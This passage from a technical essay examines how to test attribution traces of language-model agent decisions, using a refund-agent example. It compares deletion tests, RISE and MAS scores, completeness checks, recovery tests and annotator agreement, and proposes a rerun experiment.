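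Suppose a trace of the refund decision assigns 0.50 to the receipt (C), 0.30 to the purchase date (A), 0.15 to the unopened item (B) and 0.05 to the customer's greeting. A deletion test removes them in that order and recomputes the probability of the original text after each removal. The probabilities below are made up and are expressed as fractions of the probability with nothing removed.

| Removed so far | Remaining probability | Remaining share of the score | Gap |
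|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| C, A | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Everything | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |

RISE is the average remaining probability, 0.20. MAS adds the average gap, for a total of 0.26. A trace with the reverse order might leave probabilities of 1.00, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.10, for a much worse RISE of 0.65. If the original trace had given 0.97 to the receipt and 0.01 to everything else, RISE would still be 0.20, but MAS would rise to 0.385.

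Pan and colleagues' printed MAS formula compares the remaining probability with the share of the score already removed. Under this formula, the well-matched trace described above would score 0.81, and no trace could score below 0.5, because removing the highest scores first removes at least half of the total on average. All of FlashTrace's reported MAS scores are below 0.5, so the experiments presumably used the share not yet removed.

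Pan and colleagues delete the input in blocks of 5%, or about 51 tokens from a 1,024-token prompt, so the order of tokens within a block doesn't affect RISE. The recovery cut-off, at the top 10% of the ranking, covers only the first two of 20 deletions. Moving every key token from the top of the ranking to just below that cut-off can therefore worsen RISE by at most 0.10. As a result, a large gap in recovery rate, like FlashTrace's lead over IFR on variable tracking, can come with a small gap in RISE.

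Deletion also produces unnatural text. Near the end of the test, the prompt is mostly padding or end-of-text markers, which may cause part of the fall in probability.

Counting wins can overstate the evidence. CAGE scored better in all 120 of its deletion comparisons, but these are 60 pairs of closely related results, because MAS includes RISE as one of its terms.

### Why re-scoring a transcript is not enough

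A deletion test keeps the text the pipeline originally wrote, so if the note already reads "eligible", the test can miss that the refund depended on A.

Scoring the note as well gives credit to A, but also to the customer's name if the note contains a greeting. Suppose the greeting becomes 1,000 times less likely without the message that contains the name. The table shows the RISE scores of three traces (lower is better), again assuming that the steps are separate calls and that each follows its rule 98% of the time.

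| Order of the inputs in the trace | Decision only, original note kept | Note and decision, original text kept | Decision only, both steps rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, name | 0.51 | 0.010 | 0.03 |
| C, name, A, B | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| Name, A, B, C | 0.76 | 0.0003 | 0.28 |

Scoring only the decision favours the trace that ranks facts A and B last, even though both were necessary. Scoring the note as well favours the trace that ranks the name first, even though the name has no effect on the refund. When both steps are rerun, that trace correctly gets the worst score.

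Even with reruns, this test barely separates the other two traces, because removing any one of the three facts leads to a refusal. The analyst could instead remove everything and restore the inputs in order. The pipeline would approve the refund again after three inputs with the first trace and after four with the second. Removing one input at a time would also work.

Pan and colleagues' joint score has the same weakness, and longer reasoning makes it worse. In a response with 300 tokens of reasoning and a five-token answer, the answer makes up less than 2% of the scored text.

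*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* is less clear about what its test scores. The test measures the probability of the "original output", and elsewhere the paper uses "output" for the sentences being explained, which may be only the final answer. If the test scores only those sentences, it measures direct influence, and a trace that counts only direct influence should do well. Such a trace even uses the same masking as the test when its base method is sentence deletion. CAGE still beat the direct-only trace every time, which hints that the score included the reasoning. But CAGE may also have been better at finding sentences that matter in combination, since the test removes sentences cumulatively.

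Both tests remove only prompt text, so they check the final scores of the prompt sentences or tokens, but not the links within the reasoning that produced those scores.

Nguyen's rule helps an analyst choose between these tests: a test should change the same text as the attribution and hold the same text fixed. To measure A's direct influence, the analyst should keep the note and score the decision. To find what shaped the whole response, the analyst should keep the response's text and score all of it. A trace of how A affected the refund by any route lets the note change, so its test has to generate the note again.

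The last case extends the rule beyond Nguyen's examples, in which the test always re-scores the original text. The rule also applies to scores for steps or agents. Nguyen notes that if the attribution scores stages of generation, removing tokens does not test those scores, so the analyst has to remove or alter a stage.

### When completeness and deletion disagree

An analyst can easily check completeness by adding up the scores, but this check is a poor substitute for a deletion test. In Nguyen's mixture-of-experts experiment, the sum of the scores differed from the true change in output by a median of 47%, even with 200 integration steps, yet the rankings beat random orders on 91% of outputs in the deletion test.

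For each output, Nguyen changed 12 token positions in order of their scores and compared the result with those from five random orders. Larger completeness errors were associated with slightly worse rankings, but they explained at most about 7% of the variation in ranks.

The two measures can disagree because completeness depends on the total of the scores, while a ranking depends only on their relative size. A method that doubled every correct score would have an error of 100% and a perfect ranking. The error also depends on how many steps the analyst uses to approximate the integral. On a model that generates text by filling in masked tokens, the error fell from 26% with 128 steps to 18% with 256.

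A random order is a weak baseline, since an uninformative ranking would beat it about half the time. The experiment also used the rankings to explain single tokens with all the earlier text in place, so it does not show that the rankings would work well for tracing a decision through a pipeline.

Passing the completeness check doesn't guarantee that a trace is reliable either. Nguyen cites a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) showing that complete and linear methods can do no better than random guessing on some tasks, such as finding features a model wrongly relies on.

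### Evidence that is correct but unused

Recovery tests don't require masking any text, but researchers have to know the relevant evidence in advance. In RULER's retrieval tasks, researchers hide a sentence among a set of essays, and that sentence gives a "magic number" for some key. The model can't guess the number, so if it answers correctly, it almost certainly used the sentence. Pan and colleagues keep only correct answers for their main tests, because the reasoning behind a wrong answer may itself be faulty.

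HotpotQA is different because its questions are about real people and places. A model may already know the political party of a former governor of Hawaii and answer without using the passage that names it. The passage is then correct and relevant but has no influence on the answer. A faithful trace would give it a low score, and the recovery test would count that low score as a failure.

Rerunning the agent without a passage is only a partial check, because the agent may have used the passage the first time even if the answer doesn't change.

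The labels can also be too coarse. In the retrieval tasks, every token of a planted sentence counts as key evidence, including the wording that all the planted sentences share. Eight sentences of 20 tokens each would contain 160 key tokens, but the top 10% of a 1,024-token prompt is only 102 tokens, so even a perfect ranking could recover no more than 64% of them.

Other tests make the irrelevant text too easy to recognise. Walker and Ewetz, for example, add the distractor "Unrelated sentence." to their Math problems. A method that gives this distractor a low score might still confuse two plausible facts, such as the purchase dates of two different orders.

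Recovery and deletion tests can rank methods differently. When the model tracked variables through three chains, AttnLRP recovered more of the key tokens than IFR, but IFR had a much better RISE score (0.161 against 0.319, where lower is better). Similarly, with CAGE on the Math problems, Integrated Gradients covered the relevant sentences better than sentence deletion on the larger Qwen model but had a worse RISE score (0.196 against 0.154). One likely reason is that sentence deletion scores text in nearly the same way as the deletion test. A method that does well on both kinds of test is a safer choice than one that does very well on only one.

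### What agreement with annotators means

Researchers can use annotated graphs to test traces of realistic conversations, but Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics measure agreement with an annotation standard, not with the model's internal causal graph.

Under their instructions, annotators leave out a message that only states a general goal, such as "I need to update my address", unless the turn they are explaining responds to it. Yet the agent might not have changed the address without that message, so a trace that includes it could be causally correct and still lose points for precision.

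The opposite problem occurs when the agent restates a policy, such as the time limit for a refund. The recorded conversations do not contain the policy, so the annotators assign no source to these claims. The agent probably got the time limit from its instructions, but a trace of the transcript cannot show this.

In one experiment, Tang and colleagues replaced 19 wrong values that agents had written with corrected ones. For example, an agent had said that an appointment would end at 2:00 PM, and they changed this to 2:00 AM, the time in an earlier tool result. Tokengeist with average attention found the annotated turns with an F1 of 0.79, compared with 0.38 for a single pass. This shows that Tokengeist can find support for a claim in a transcript, which is useful for fact-checking. But the agents never wrote the corrected values, so the results don't establish what caused the agents' output.

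Agreement between annotators doesn't establish causation. Three language models that followed the same instructions chose very similar sets of turns, with an average F1 of 0.91 to 0.93. Their agreement with a fourth model, which had followed earlier instructions, was 0.85 to 0.86. Tang and colleagues attribute part of this gap to the instructions.

Tang and colleagues had open models regenerate the agents' turns without changing any inputs, so those runs don't test whether removing a source the trace identified would have changed the text.

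### Systems with a planted cause

Researchers can be certain of the cause only if they wrote the rule that produces the output. The linear model that Nguyen used to check the code, the small programs in Shah's replay tests and the refund formula A · B · C all meet this condition. RULER does not, because researchers plant the evidence but do not control how the model uses it.

As a compromise, researchers could have a language model write the note and a short program make the decision. The note would vary as it does in a real agent, but researchers would know exactly which words the program used. They could then check, for example, whether a trace wrongly credits the customer's name.

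### Comparing composed scores with regenerated outcomes

The deletion tests of CAGE and FlashTrace keep the original text, and Tokengeist's replays keep the original inputs. Jiang and colleagues came closer when they removed or corrupted agents and compared the drop in the final score with each agent's credit. The same kind of comparison for original inputs could work as follows:

1. Run an agent that uses an open model on 50 tasks in a simulation. Each task should end in a clear choice, such as a refund or a refusal, and have about ten original inputs, including some irrelevant text.
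2. Score the inputs of each recorded run with CAGE, FlashTrace and a method that counts only direct influence.
3. Replace one input at a time with the baseline that the attribution method used, and rerun the whole pipeline 20 times. Also rerun it 20 times with nothing changed.
4. Record how much each replacement changes the rate of the original choice. For comparison, measure how much it changes the probability of the original text.
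5. For each task, calculate the rank correlation between each method's scores and the changes in the agent's choices.

This would take 11,000 runs. With 20 runs in each condition, the estimated effect of a single input could be off by about 31 percentage points. That is precise enough to identify most necessary facts but not to rank the weaker ones. Researchers could split the reruns into two halves and correlate the effects between them to show how much of any disagreement comes from noise. If a fact appears twice, they should also remove both copies together and compare the effect with the sum of the copies' individual scores.

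In the refund agent, removing A or B would lower the refund rate by 92 percentage points, removing C would lower it by 94, and removing the name would have no effect. A good trace should therefore give A, B and C similar scores and the name a score close to zero. If CAGE or FlashTrace predicted these changes better than direct influence did, that would be good evidence that tracing through the intermediate text works. If they were better only at predicting changes in the probability of the original text, they would be better only at explaining the recorded wording.
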